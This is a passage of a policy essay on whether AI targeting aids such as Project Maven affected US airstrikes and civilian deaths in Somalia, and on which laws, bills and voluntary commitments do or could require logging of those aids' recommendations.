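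The rules also changed in the same year, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* adds that lower-level commanders could now authorise strikes. Strikes were rising before the software arrived. Amnesty International's figures, cited by the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, show that they rose to at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018.

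More recent numbers also suggest that policy matters a great deal. The United States carried out 10 strikes in Somalia in 2024 and 124 in 2025, Africom told Sampson (2026, *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*). The Pentagon had Maven in both years, but the administration changed, and a directive from Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to strike. An Africom spokeswoman linked the directive to the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

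It isn't clear how much anyone used the early detectors. Manson reports that analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the first algorithms. According to Bot Mutiny, her book put the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on footage from there. If few strikes in 2018 involved Maven, the software can't have caused much of the increase.

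*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Intercept's version of the analysis, argues that no evidence supports the advocates' claim of reduced harm. That conclusion is sound, and the article doesn't go further and claim that Maven caused the deaths. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no figures from the company to support this.

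Analysts could use logs to identify which of the 153 strikes began with a Maven detection, then compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules of engagement. They would still struggle to reach a general conclusion, because reliably detecting a difference between 14 and 21 per cent takes about 460 strikes in each group. For a single strike, though, they could quickly determine from the log whether an aid had played any part.

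The official figures can't fill the gap. In one report, the US conceded two civilian deaths in Somalia and none for the year before, as Airwars noted at the time. Amnesty found evidence of 14 between October 2017 and December 2018. Africom stopped giving reporters its casualty assessments in spring 2025. Researchers at West Point's counter-terrorism centre, cited by IBTimes UK, said this made independent verification essentially impossible.

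### What the law already requires

No treaty appears to require a log of an aid's recommendations. Additional Protocol I obliges its members to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful, but lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software that only recommends targets. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them before a court. This is hard without records, but the conventions don't specify which to keep.

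Domestic law is also general. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately but does not list the fields that a targeting aid's records should contain. The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This requirement is binding, but it covers models and does not specify what a unit must record about each decision. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

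In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft 2027 defence bill that would require AI systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters and the people involved have usually survived and can explain what happened.

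A requirement to record data and logic covers only the software's part of a decision. A unit could comply by saving the score, threshold and inputs for number 27 and still have no record of what the reviewer saw, how long they looked or why they refused.

The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require a senior official to verify that a system's interfaces let commanders exercise judgment before the system enters service. Each verification would be valid for three years. The bill also calls for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the system's use, which is the right approach when bombing has altered a city.

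The Coons-Reed bill has gaps in its coverage of target-recognition aids. It sorts autonomous weapons by their danger to human life, but AI capabilities by whether they use private data or would disrupt the department's mission if they failed. An aid could mark a school as a barracks without disrupting the mission. A lawyer might also argue that an aid falls under the bill's exception for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", although other clauses are plainly meant to cover AI that isn't a weapon. The bill also lets an official waive an updated legal review when a capability is deployed in a real conflict, which is when its circumstances are most likely to have changed.

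The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for testing. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so Congress could assign the office work that it lacks the staff to do.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Negotiators were still working on the bill, and the AI clauses could still change or disappear. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a Senate vote to end debate on taking up its bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, and that the House passed a separate version on 22 July, 216 to 212. The delay is not unusual, since such acts pass on average 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also has a section demanding a progress report on the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy and another on gaps in intelligence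 gathering in Africa, where better intelligence might help establish whom strikes kill.

### Commitments without the force of law

The Pentagon has had guidance on responsible AI since a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported on how well project teams follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, describes the results. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Some of these ten projects identify targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions.

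Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. Four officials said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with it, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after it entered service. Six had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these results. Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

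The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the shortage and define more clearly what its oversight body must do. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidance is a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

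Britain's written policy goes further. In 2024, its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the ministry's teams must follow when they develop, test and use AI. That makes it stronger than a statement of principles, but it is internal policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament.

In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members made a political commitment to six principles of responsible use, including "explainability and traceability". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is also non-binding. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, so a military could meet the audit provision without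 showing its logs to outsiders.

A future treaty on autonomous weapons may not help either. In November 2026, states discussed whether to begin negotiating one under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As Bot Mutiny notes, the working definition covers systems that both select and strike a target, so it would leave out Maven. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticizes the lack of a US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. These voluntary texts would not create such a rule.

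### Secrecy, security and self-incrimination

Militaries object that logs would expose how they gather intelligence. Africom, for instance, withholds details of units and equipment to protect its operations. When Amnesty reported civilian deaths in Somalia, the command replied that secret intelligence contradicted the findings. That may have been true, and an informant's life could depend on keeping the intelligence secret. But according to UA.News, the command has also acknowledged harm from its own operations after first denying any.

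Logs can be audited without being published. Inspectors with security clearance could read complete entries, legislators could receive error rates by type of target, and the public could see how many cases the inspectors had examined and how many they could not resolve. Some figures would still help an enemy, particularly the share of real targets that an aid misses. Someone trying to hide a launcher would find it much less useful to know how often the aid wrongly marks civilian buildings.

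A log is also attractive to thieves because it lists suspects, informants, addresses and the software's weaknesses in one place. A thief could use it to find the people who helped the force. The targeting platform already holds most of this material, so the added danger comes from keeping it for years and organizing it in a way that makes it easy to use. Encrypting the log, replacing informants' names with codes, and storing the list matching codes to names separately would reduce the risk. Deleting entries early would reduce it more, but families and courts may need them a decade later.

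Self-incrimination is harder to deal with. An officer who knows that a prosecutor may read a log entry has a reason to write something bland, copy a lawyer's formula or settle the matter by phone. Candid reports of near misses would probably disappear first. To address this problem, American civil aviation lets pilots report their own unintentional mistakes confidentially and with some protection from penalties, but the protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. A military could treat near-miss reports the same way while keeping the decision log available to investigators.

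The log can also protect the person who writes in it. Courts judge commanders by the information they had at the time, and an officer who saw only a false listing can prove it with a saved copy of the screen. Without that copy, the officer has to rely on memory and on superiors who may prefer to blame a subordinate. The log helps careful officers in units with complete records the most, and does very little for someone whose commander ordered the 20-second reviews.

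Governments also have a reason to avoid such records, because evidence that clears an officer may incriminate the state. Technical measures can't remove that incentive. If a ministry orders a unit to destroy its log, the hashes in the inspector's office will prove that the entries existed, but nobody will be able to recover what the entries said.
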